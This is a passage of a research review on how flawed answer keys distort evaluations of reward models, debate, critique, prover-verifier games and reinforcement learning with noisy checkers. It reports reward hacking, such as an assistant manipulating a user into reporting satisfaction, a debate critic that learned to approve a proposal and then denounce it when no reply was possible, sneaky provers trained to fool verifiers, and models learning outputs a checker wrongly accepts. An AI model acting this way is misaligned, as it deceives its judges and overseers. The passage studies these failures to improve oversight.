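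Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the GSM8K result to the amount of data. In their smaller experiments, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as its data grew. PRM800K has nearly 50 times as many labelled solutions as Uesato and colleagues used. Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems, which may matter too.

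### Which outcome baseline is fair?

Label errors in the test can hide the benefit of step supervision, but label errors in training can exaggerate it. A reward model trained on matched answers learns from solutions that are marked correct even though they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. These labels may be part of why it does worse than a process reward model. Lightman and colleagues wanted to know how much of the process model's advantage came from avoiding such labels and how much came from being told where the mistake is. Their large experiment could not separate these effects because its two reward models were trained on different solutions.

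They therefore ran a smaller experiment with the large process reward model in place of human annotators. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small solver and trained three series of small reward models on the same solutions, with different labels:

- Process labels: the large model's verdict on each step, up to the first one it judged wrong.
- Outcome labels from the large model: "correct" if it found no wrong step, and "incorrect" otherwise.
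- Outcome labels from the answer key: "correct" if the final answer matched.

When reward models chose among 500 solutions, those trained on process labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained on outcome labels from the large model did noticeably better than those trained on outcome labels from the answer key. So part of process supervision's advantage over answer matching comes from cleaner labels. The rest comes from knowing where the mistake is, since the process labels and the large model's outcome labels depend on the same verdicts.

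Lightman and colleagues attribute the weakness of the answer-key labels to lucky solutions, but the design cannot isolate that cause. MATH answers come in many forms, so the checker may have mislabelled some solutions by rejecting right answers. A small model may also find another model's labels easier to learn than the answer key's. The large model also makes errors. In one published example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution gives 1/6 instead of 1/3 because it overlooks that Bob now has two balls of the same colour. The large model found no mistake, but an answer key would have caught it.

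The researchers were unsure which outcome baseline was fair. Labels from the answer key are more clearly outcome supervision, but they thought MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of lucky solutions. They preferred the large model's outcome labels as a stand-in for domains where such solutions are less common, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

Uesato and colleagues expected the opposite, because they thought a wrong step spoils the answer more often in mathematics than elsewhere. In other fields, they argued, bad behaviour may even help produce a good outcome, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction. If they are right, training on outcomes in other fields would have more false positives than it does in MATH, and the answer-key baseline would be the more realistic of the two.

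The right baseline also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A developer deciding whether step labels are worth buying should compare them with the answer key, which is free. The large model's outcome labels can't replace step supervision in practice, because the large model learned to judge solutions from human step labels. They are still a good baseline for measuring how much it helps to know where a mistake is. Step supervision beat both baselines, though the size of the gain depends on which one is used.

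### Step labels made from answer keys

PRM800K was expensive, so researchers looked for ways to get step labels without annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) derived them from the answer key in *Math-Shepherd*. For each step, a language model writes several continuations, and a program checks their final answers against the key. "Hard estimation" labels the step good if at least one continuation matches the key, while "soft estimation" uses the share of continuations that match as the label.

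All the information in these step labels comes from matched answers. Hard estimation also shares a weakness with pass@N, since one lucky continuation is enough to mark a step as good. If continuations from a wrong step reach the right answer 5% of the time, at least one of eight will do so 34% of the time, and the step will be marked good. If continuations from a valid step in a hard problem reach the right answer only 10% of the time, all eight will fail 43% of the time, and the step will be marked bad.

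Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard estimation was right on 86% of them when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four continuations per step. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives. They labelled their training data using a 7-billion-parameter model and eight continuations per step, so those labels were probably less accurate.

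The reward model trained on these labels still did well when scored by answer matching. It scored 44.5% on the 500 MATH problems when choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, against 40.4% for an outcome reward model. On GSM8K the scores were 93.2% and 91.8%. It also beat a reward model trained on PRM800K when both selected Llama solutions to MATH problems. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest this was because their dataset was four times as large and contained solutions from similar models, whereas PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4. They acknowledge that the effect of the label noise is still unknown.

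All these scores depend on the answer key, which is used to label the steps, train the baseline outcome reward model, and grade the selected solutions. They are good evidence that the method finds more right answers, but much weaker evidence that it finds wrong steps, because a reward model could get the same score by predicting how likely a solver is to succeed from a given point.

### Choosing right answers and finding wrong steps

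*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, directly tests the ability to find errors. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution. Three annotators reviewed each solution at first, and up to five did if they disagreed. If no three agreed, the researchers discarded the solution, which happened about 30% of the time, so the test leaves out the most debatable cases.

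Half of the sampled solutions had the right final answer. Of those, the flawed share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the olympiad sets. This bears on the doubt about whether the baseline was fair, because on problems harder than MATH's, flawed solutions with right answers make up an even larger share of the positive labels that an outcome reward model would learn from.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, then tested reward models on Best-of-8 accuracy, judged by answer matching and averaged over seven benchmarks, and on finding errors in ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions, where the model must identify the first wrong step, and one on sound solutions, where it must find no error. The last column gives the number of successes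 on the 521 flawed solutions that reach the right answer, calculated from the published percentages.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench score | First error found, of 521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, continuation labels from *Math-Shepherd* | 64.3% | 28.9 | 19 |
| 7B, continuation labels from Qwen's own data | 65.9% | 40.1 | not reported |
| 7B, labels from a language-model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 | not reported |
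| 7B, human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 | 174 |
| 72B, outcome reward model | 68.9% | 38.9 | not reported |
| 72B, Qwen's final process reward model | 69.3% | 78.3 | 342 |

Zhang and colleagues stress that the order reverses between Best-of-8 and error finding. The model with the highest Best-of-8 score among the first four rows is poor at finding errors, while the one trained on human labels is the best at finding errors but third of four on Best-of-8. The reversal may be chance, since the four Best-of-8 scores lie within 1.6 points of each other and all fall below majority voting (66.2%). The same models are almost 28 points apart on ProcessBench, so the safer conclusion is that Best-of-8 gives hardly any information about whether a reward model can find wrong steps.

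The same pattern is clearer in the two 72-billion-parameter models, which differ by 0.4 points in matched answers and by 39 on ProcessBench. Someone who compared this pair by Best-of-8 alone would conclude that the choice between outcome and process supervision makes no difference, as the GSM8K experiment seemed to suggest. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two models had different training data and the outcome reward model had to score partial solutions, which it was not built to do.

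Some process reward models also shift towards judging answers. Developers usually score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, so the lowest score has the most influence on the ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the models they examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They argue that tuning a reward model for Best-of-N pushes it in this direction. A model can even lose points for rejecting a flawed solution with the right answer, if the sound-looking alternative it prefers has the wrong answer.

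For their own reward models, the Qwen researchers combined continuation labels with verdicts from a language-model judge and kept only the solutions on which both methods located the error in the same place, which removed about 60% of the data. On ProcessBench, a reward model trained on the remaining data matched one trained on all of the judge's labels and clearly beat one trained on all of the continuation labels. The three models performed nearly the same on Best-of-N.

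These results weaken the claim that labels derived from answers can outdo human ones. When the Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset, the version trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels scored slightly lower than the PRM800K version on matched answers and about half as high on ProcessBench. The results also cast doubt on any ranking of process reward models based on a difference of a point or two in Best-of-N scores. Lightman and colleagues' main result is better supported, because their lead was large and they had human labels for the steps.

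Finding errors in a fixed set of solutions is still a different task from choosing a sound solution from many. A reward model that misses a third of the flawed solutions on ProcessBench may do worse when it picks the one it scores highest out of a thousand, because this selection favours solutions whose flaws the model fails to detect. Lightman and colleagues saw something like this with their outcome reward model, whose score on the easiest fifth of MATH problems fell slightly as the number of solutions grew.

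### Comparing reasoning at equal accuracy

A cleaner test of process supervision holds matched answers constant and compares the reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) does this for models trained by reinforcement learning. Training on outcomes alone raised accuracy slightly, to between 53.4% and 54.1%, but sharply reduced the quality of the reasoning. Adding process supervision gave the same accuracy with much better reasoning.

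The researchers then compared the most accurate version of a model trained on outcomes alone with a process-supervised version of similar accuracy. The process-supervised version still reasoned considerably better. The most accurate outcome-trained version often reasoned worse than an earlier version from the same training run, even though it gave more right answers. This is more direct evidence about reasoning than a Best-of-N score. But like the GSM8K experiment, it concerns solvers, so it does not show how much better a process reward model is at selecting sound solutions.

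## What do answer keys do to debate, critique and weak-to-strong results?

Lightman and colleagues used the answer key to decide whether a reward model had picked a good solution. Debate, critique and weak-to-strong experiments also depend on answer keys, but each uses them for a different purpose, so the same kind of error can have different effects.

| Experiment | What the key decides | Error that matters most | Usual effect on the result |
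|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over two given options | Which option is right | Wrong keys and ambiguous problems | Shrinks the difference between protocols |
| Debate over one proposed solution | Whether the judge should have approved it | Right answers that the checker rejects | Raises the judge's apparent false positive rate |
| Critique of a solution | Whether an objection was justified | Flawed solutions with right answers | Counts real discoveries as false alarms |
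| Prover–verifier games | What the provers earn and the verifier learns | Flawed solutions with right answers, and wrong keys | Leaves the verifier unable to detect some flaws |
| Weak-to-strong training | How accurate the teacher and student are | Answers that hide how bad the steps were | Makes unequal teachers look equal |

### Two options and one key

Kenton and colleagues turned GSM8K into a choice between two answers by having Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short Python programs for each problem and running them. A program whose output matched the answer key became the right option, and one with a different output became the wrong option, so the wrong options are mistakes a model actually made. For a logic task in the same study, they instead took a correct chain of reasoning and made the wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not".

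This design removes extraction and formatting errors, because the judge only answers 1 or 2 and nobody has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Errors in the problems and keys remain, and the way of choosing options probably concentrates some of them. A problem is usable only if its 32 programs include at least one match and one miss. If the model solves a clear problem 99% of the time, the 32 programs will include a miss only 28% of the time. If a problem is ambiguous and the model takes each of two readings half the time, both outputs will almost certainly appear, so the problem is nearly four times as likely to be usable as the clear one.

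A problem with a wrong answer key is usable only if some program reproduces the wrong number. The option labelled incorrect may then contain the true answer, which reverses the label. A perfect judge loses a point for each reversed label, as in the earlier calculation of the judge's ceiling.

The label also depends only on what a program prints. A program could reach the face-mask answer of 12 through the same faulty reasoning as the solution Uesato and colleagues published and still be the right option. A judge that noticed the fault could not report it, because its only other choice was a program that prints a wrong number. The researchers did not grade the judge's reasoning either. In the main experiments the judge stated only its choice, so a judge persuaded by a false argument for the right option scored the same as one that had checked the arithmetic.

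The main results pool GSM8K with four other tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. On these tasks, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The comparison with a judge answering alone was less favourable to debate:

- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
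- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debater, did better alone too.

All the protocols used the same questions and labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain debate's lead over consultancy. Label errors could have hidden a small advantage for debate over the judge answering alone, but the sample size matters more. Each task had 128 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way for a judge who is right 80% of the time.

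Label errors matter more in the part of the study where the consultant chose which answer to defend. Its choice matched the label on 84% of questions in this group of tasks. Kenton and colleagues examined the questions it got wrong, since a supervisor most needs to notice those errors. They found that judges resisted a wrong choice much better in debate than in consultancy, but did slightly worse in debate when the choice was right.

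Suppose that 2% of the labels are reversed and that the consultant is as accurate on those questions as on the rest. About 11% of the consultant's choices that are marked wrong would then be right, and a judge who correctly agreed with them would be counted as fooled. These cases dilute debate's advantage, because the two protocols differ less when the consultant is right. Label errors that hardly affect the overall score can therefore considerably affect the results for a small subgroup.

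The researchers also read 24 debates from two other tasks in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong option. On the logic task, 11 of the 12 mistakes were the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the "wrong" answer had won by choosing a reading that supported it. Up to half of the sampled TruthfulQA mistakes may therefore be due more to the question than to the judge.

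### Judging one solution at a time

A judge who chooses between two options never has to reject both. Elasky and Nakasako instead had debaters write their own solutions and let the judge approve both, one or neither (*Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, February 2026). The tasks were programming problems, with automatic tests as the answer key, and ARC-AGI visual puzzles, which require the solver to produce an exact grid.

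Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one, by 5.1 points. Showing the judge only the proposed solutions, without arguments, worked at least as well as either protocol in nearly every condition.

Debate did worst on the programming problems. When two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a solution, the judge approved 90% of the wrong ones after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdict was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

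The researchers later blamed faulty tests and specifications instead. This is possible, because a judge who approves a good program looks gullible if a faulty test fails it. But at least 60% of the programs counted as wrong would have to be right for such faults to explain the whole rise from 30% to 90%, so the judge's credulity probably explains part of it.

Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 tasks in the original benchmark, BigCodeBench, and ambiguous specifications in 208. Repairing these flaws raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points, at least four times debate's lead in the one condition it won.

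Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reported more encouraging results in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, published in June, which used a gentler protocol. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second, the critic, decides whether to agree with it. They exchange rebuttals, and a weaker judge approves or rejects the solution.

They also dropped the programming benchmarks BigCodeBench and APPS, as well as Omni-MATH, because of poor labels. They dropped four more, including an earlier version of ARC-AGI, because their models already scored nearly as high as the labels allowed. That left CodeContests+ (programming) and ARC-AGI-2 (logic), and in June they added three sets of competition mathematics: IMO-AnswerBench, UCMO and the hard part of OlymMATH.

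The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising right and wrong solutions. If the proposer is right 61% of the time, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 38%.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
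| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in four of the eight rows and by 6 points in a fifth, and the other three differences were small. Elasky and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic's opening statement alone cut the Qwen judge's approval of wrong programs by 35 points and the Gemini judge's approval of wrong grids by about 20. The Opus judge's gain came instead from approving more of the right grids, up 33 points, though its approval of wrong grids also rose by about 8 points.

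Debate's mathematics results are weaker than the comparison with consultancy suggests. Consultancy, in which the solver defends its solution, lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points in all three rows compared with showing the solution alone. Against the same baseline, debate raised the score by 5 points in one row, made no difference in the second and lowered it by 5 points in the third.

The size of the gain also depends on the measure. For the larger Qwen judge in mathematics, debate leads consultancy by 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 points in accuracy. The lead is 6.3 points in balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight.

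A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards judges whose approvals and rejections are more balanced. The researchers replied that on the programming problems, random guessing at the debate judge's approval rate would score only 1 point higher than random guessing at the consultancy judge's rate, while the measured difference was 14 points. They found that the gains in all five successful rows remained significant when they used the Youden index, which is zero for any random guesser.

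### How a strict checker makes judges look gullible

Label errors shrink a judge's Youden index (here its approval rate for right solutions minus its approval rate for wrong ones) by a factor that depends on the solver as well as the checker. Let *a* be the share of credited solutions that are right and *b* the share of uncredited solutions that are wrong. If the judge's verdicts depend only on whether a solution is right, then

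measured index = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true index

Suppose a solver is right on 70 of 100 problems, and the checker rejects 7 of those answers but credits no wrong ones. Then *a* is 1, and *b* is 30/37, or 0.81. A judge who approves 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones appears to approve 33% of wrong ones, because 7 of the 37 solutions marked wrong are right. If debate cuts the judge's actual approval rate for wrong solutions from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls only from 33% to 25%.

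The distortion is greater for a stronger solver. If it is right on 95 problems and the checker again rejects a tenth of its right answers, about two thirds of the uncredited solutions are right. The judge's measured index is then only about a third of its true value. Benchmarks on which the solver rarely fails are therefore poor tests of a judge, even if the checker is no worse. This supports Elasky and colleagues' decision to drop benchmarks their models had nearly solved.

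Improving the labels helps for the same reason. The researchers report that they greatly improved the labels of IMO-AnswerBench, but they do not explain how, and they give no error rate for any of the three mathematics sets. Since every protocol in a row uses the same labels, the remaining errors probably shrink the differences between protocols more often than they create them.

These calculations take answer correctness as the target. Two of the researchers' mathematics transcripts show why it can be the wrong target for a debate experiment. In one, a problem about distributing candy to 25 students, the proposer answered 300 and the critic declared the derivation sound, but the key had a different answer. The label correctly recorded a failure of the critic. In the other, the solution depended on the claim that a certain ratio is largest for an evenly decreasing sequence. The critic accepted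 this claim without proving it, and nobody in the debate checked it. The label still recorded a success because the final answer was right.

### Critics that find real flaws

If the critic in the second example had objected that the claim about sequences needed a proof, the objection would have counted as a false alarm, because the solution's final answer matched the key. A judge who accepted the objection would have lost a point.

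The table shows how this error affects the score of an ideal critic, which flags every solution with a flawed step and no others, when it is graded against the key. The calculation uses the shares of flawed solutions from *ProcessBench*, in which half of the solutions had the right final answer, and assumes that the key and checker make no errors.

| Problem set | Right answers with a flawed step | Ideal critic's accuracy against the key | Share of its flags the key confirms |
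|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 98% | 97% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 91% | 84% |
| First olympiad set | 32.2% | 84% | 76% |
| Second olympiad set | 51.8% | 74% | 66% |

A critic could score 100% on every row without reading the steps, by solving every problem correctly itself and comparing answers. Scoring critics by answer matching therefore favours those that recompute the answer over those that read the argument, and the bias is largest on hard problems. The solvers were models from 2024 or earlier, so the share of flawed solutions may be lower for current models on the same problems.

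A critic can also learn to exploit the difference between an incomplete argument and a wrong answer. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) describes experiments in which one copy of Qwen3-30B proposed solutions to MATH problems and another criticised them. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged the debates, and the researchers trained both debaters on its verdicts. A language-model grader measured whether the proposals were correct but did not reward the debaters.

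Under one version of the protocol, the judge rejected more and more correct proposals as training went on. The critic had learned to attack every proposal in strong language, for example by declaring that the proposal was not a complete proof. The critic also learned to call the proposal correct in its first statement and denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposals still became more accurate.

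The researchers call these objections spurious, and judged by answer correctness they clearly are, since the critic called correct proposals incorrect. Whether they are also spurious when judged by soundness depends on the proposal, because a short solution to a MATH problem often isn't a complete proof. The label can't be used to distinguish a critic that has found a missing argument from one that makes the same complaint about everything. The reversal between the critic's first and last statements is better evidence of manipulation than the rise in rejections. The published results come from a single random seed, and the researchers worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy.

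Researchers can check whether an objection is justified by having someone read the solution, as *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* did for its 90 flagged solutions with right answers. They can also use solutions whose flaws are already known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) provides five such datasets, including one in mathematics, with long solutions that experts have verified and flawed ones with the errors marked. A critic that finds a marked error gets credit regardless of the final answer.

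Human annotators can also miss subtle mistakes, as the low agreement between Uesato and colleagues' annotators suggests. A critic that finds a mistake the annotators missed loses credit, just as it would under an answer key.

Formal proofs avoid this problem because a program checks every step. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) includes miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions per problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then selected the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest, which imitates what training against that judge would reward.

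Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the judge more confident but worsened results on the programming problems. Adding a critic reduced this problem on both the programming and Lean tasks. But on Lean, letting the proposer reply to the critic made its solutions less accurate and the judge more likely to approve them, and giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate. The main experiments used only 28 problems across three domains, so they are weak evidence about mathematics in general. They suggest that debate can mislead a judge even on tasks where Lean rejects flawed proofs.

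### Provers and verifiers that share a key

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI use the answer key to determine which solutions to GSM8K problems are correct, and train a small verifier to predict this. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. They repeat the training over several rounds, so the verifier learns from new attempts to fool it.

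The method made solutions easier for people to check. As training progressed, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

"Correct" in this game means that the final answer matches the key. The helpful prover can therefore be rewarded for a flawed derivation if the answer is right and the verifier finds the solution convincing. The sneaky prover is rewarded only for wrong answers, so it isn't trained to write such derivations. The verifier's training data label every flawed solution with a right answer as correct, and neither prover is rewarded for exposing the mistake. More rounds can make the verifier better at catching wrong answers without teaching it to catch these flaws. GSM8K limits this problem because few solutions to its questions reach the right answer through flawed steps, but the same game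 on olympiad problems would train the verifier on many more such solutions.

If an answer key is wrong, the true solution is labeled incorrect, and it is probably also the most convincing solution with that label. The sneaky prover can then win by solving the problem correctly, and the verifier learns to reject the true solution.

As the verifier improves, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of the sneaky prover's successes. Suppose 1% of keys are wrong, the sneaky prover submits the true solution to each of those problems, and the verifier accepts 95% of sound solutions. If the verifier also accepts 10% of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, about 9% of that prover's successes are correct answers. If it accepts only 2% of the wrong solutions, the share rises to about a third. An experimenter who attributed all the remaining successes to weaknesses in the verifier would be mistaken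 about a third of the time.

### Teachers with the same error rate

*Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) shows that the obvious measure of a weak teacher in weak-to-strong mathematics experiments, the share of its solutions that match the answer key, can be a poor guide to the teacher's value. The researchers trained models on teachers' solutions to hard mathematics problems and varied the quality of those solutions. Students trained on sets with the same share of wrong final answers, but different shares of wrong steps, could differ by 30% in accuracy on MATH.

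The cookie problem from GSM8K shows how this can happen. One teacher correctly finds that Beth bakes 96 cookies, then divides by 16 and gets 7. Another adds 4, 24 and 16 and answers 44. Neither answer matches the key, but a student can learn the right method from the first solution and nothing useful from the second. Suppose each teacher writes 100 five-step solutions, 60 of which end in a wrong answer, and the first teacher makes one mistake in each of these while the second makes four. Both teachers have a measured accuracy of 40%, but 12% of the first teacher's steps are wrong, compared with 48% of the second's.

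The researchers also found that solutions to hard problems could be more useful for training than perfectly correct solutions to easier parts of the same problems, even if 90% of the hard solutions had wrong final answers. An experimenter who chose training data only by whether final answers matched would probably have chosen the easier set.

The severity of errors also affects the performance gap recovered. Suppose both teachers above score 40% and the ceiling model scores 80%. If the first teacher's student reaches 70% and the second's reaches 55%, the students recover 75% and 38% of the gap. If two research groups each used one of these teachers with a different training method, the difference could look like an advantage of one method, even though the teachers were equally accurate.

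Lucky answers also distort the measure because the weak teacher is likely to have the largest share of flawed solutions among those marked correct. Suppose the teacher, student and ceiling model score 40%, 60% and 80% by matched answers, and 30%, 10% and 5% of their credited solutions are flawed. By matched answers, the student recovers half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. If only sound solutions count, the scores become 28%, 54% and 76%, and the student recovers 54% of the gap. Answer matching slightly understates the student's progress here because the teacher gets the most undeserved credit.

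## What happens when the imperfect label is also the training signal?

So far, the answer key has mostly been used to grade finished solutions. Reinforcement learning on matched answers also uses it to reward solutions, which trains the model to write similar ones more often, so a wrong label can change the model as well as its score. The damage depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the model can learn to produce the solutions that the checker misjudges.

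### One training step

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps for each problem:

1. The model writes a group of solutions, often eight.
2. The checker gives a reward of 1 to each solution whose final answer matches the key and 0 to the others.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
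4. The program adjusts the model so that solutions above the average become more likely and solutions below it less likely.

Subtracting the group's average reward cancels a constant false positive rate. Suppose half of the solutions are right, and the checker credits 90% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The group's average reward is 0.475, so right solutions average 0.425 above it and wrong ones 0.425 below. If both rates were 10 percentage points higher, all the averages would rise by 0.1 and both differences would stay the same. A perfect checker would give differences of 0.5, so the errors shrink the signal to 0.85 of its full size, which is the Youden index *J*.

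In general, a wrong solution earns *f* on average and a right one earns *f* + *J*, so the group average is *f* + *Jq*, where *q* is the share of right solutions. Subtracting the group average cancels *f* and leaves *J*(1 − *q*) for right solutions and −*Jq* for wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling by *J* is exact only before the division by the standard deviation, which also depends on the error rates.

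Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when a model repeats these steps many times. After the division, the gap between right and wrong solutions is *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, the share of wrong solutions shrinks towards zero. If *J* is zero, the share doesn't change on average, and if *J* is negative, it grows until the model gets everything wrong. Random errors should therefore slow learning without changing the final result, and at *J* = 0.5 training should take roughly twice as many steps.

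The prediction depends on two conditions. The model must sometimes solve the problem before training, because the algorithm can only make existing solutions more frequent. Training must also not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Many developers add such a penalty, and the theory then predicts that accuracy settles at a level that depends on *J*, so noise lowers the final accuracy too.

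Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems, using unit tests instead of an answer key. They flipped the tests' verdicts at chosen rates while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
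| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when *J* was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was slightly negative. The runs still differed widely in accuracy when the experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it doesn't show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy.

The two rows with *J* = 0.3 differ because of the division by σ. When all the errors are false negatives, only correct solutions get credit, and few do, so a credited solution is far above its group's average relative to σ. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, in groups of eight, the expected gap between right and wrong solutions is about 33% of its noise-free size with false negatives and 27% with false positives. Rad and colleagues predict that false negatives slow learning more than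 false positives do at the end of training, when nearly every solution is right. They cite the difference between these rows as support, but it goes in the opposite direction.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Mathematical tasks give some support to the idea that models can tolerate random noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a fraction of the questions, so that wrong answers earned credit and right ones earned nothing. With 40% of questions reversed, *J* is only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. That is about 95% of the gain it made with clean rewards, which took it to 75.85%. With half of the questions reversed, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

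Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions, even though *J* was 0.4. A Qwen model may also tolerate label noise unusually well on this benchmark. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, against 29.1 points from correct ones. Most of that gain disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. If a model has already seen the problems, a high score after noisy training is weak evidence of how well it learned from the noisy labels.

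The effect of noise also depends on whether it reverses labels for whole groups or for individual solutions. Plesner and colleagues, again according to Gupta and Joshi, found that reversing the labels of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual labels lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that many groups contain only wrong solutions. Reversing such a group leaves all its rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from it. When 10% of individual labels are reversed, at least one of eight wrong solutions receives credit 57% of the time, and the algorithm then strongly promotes it.

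Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors best organises these results. An error is random if its probability, given whether the solution is correct, does not depend on the question or the response. It is systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as its format. In their tests on arithmetic tasks, random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives that covered a whole domain made accuracy level off early. Systematic false positives were the most dangerous, because the model could learn to write whatever the checker wrongly accepted. One cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%.

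The theory of *J* doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every wrong solution has the same chance of credit. During training, a model can raise its own false positive rate by producing more of the wrong solutions that the checker tends to accept. This can happen even if the initial rate is low, as long as the model sometimes produces such solutions and they reliably earn credit.

Cai and colleagues found that systematic errors caused a large loss in accuracy, with no sign of exploitation that looked deliberate. They gave wrong answers a 20% chance of credit and rejected right answers 5% or 45% of the time, depending on the format. *J* was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, and a model should learn at either value. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. Errors by model judges can also lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that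 were right at most 81% of the time pushed a model below its starting accuracy, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

Wrong answer keys are also systematic errors if they match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang replaced keys with wrong answers that the model itself had given, and Gupta and Joshi report that this caused an average drop of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. Random reversals and wrong keys can therefore have the same measured error rate but quite different effects.

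### Training runs that repaired false negatives

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. This reduces the training signal, because the model learns nothing from a group of solutions that all earn the same reward. Xu and colleagues measured this loss by having language models regrade solutions during training. Early on, the PRIME checker marked all eight solutions wrong for about half of the problems, but only 35% of the problems had no correct solution. By the end, about half of the problems had produced at least one correct solution that the checker rejected.

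Xu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, using their small verifier, TinyV, to review everything PRIME rejected. The average over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other. They had chosen the 5,000 training problems because these produced false negatives, so the gain on an ordinary training set is probably smaller.

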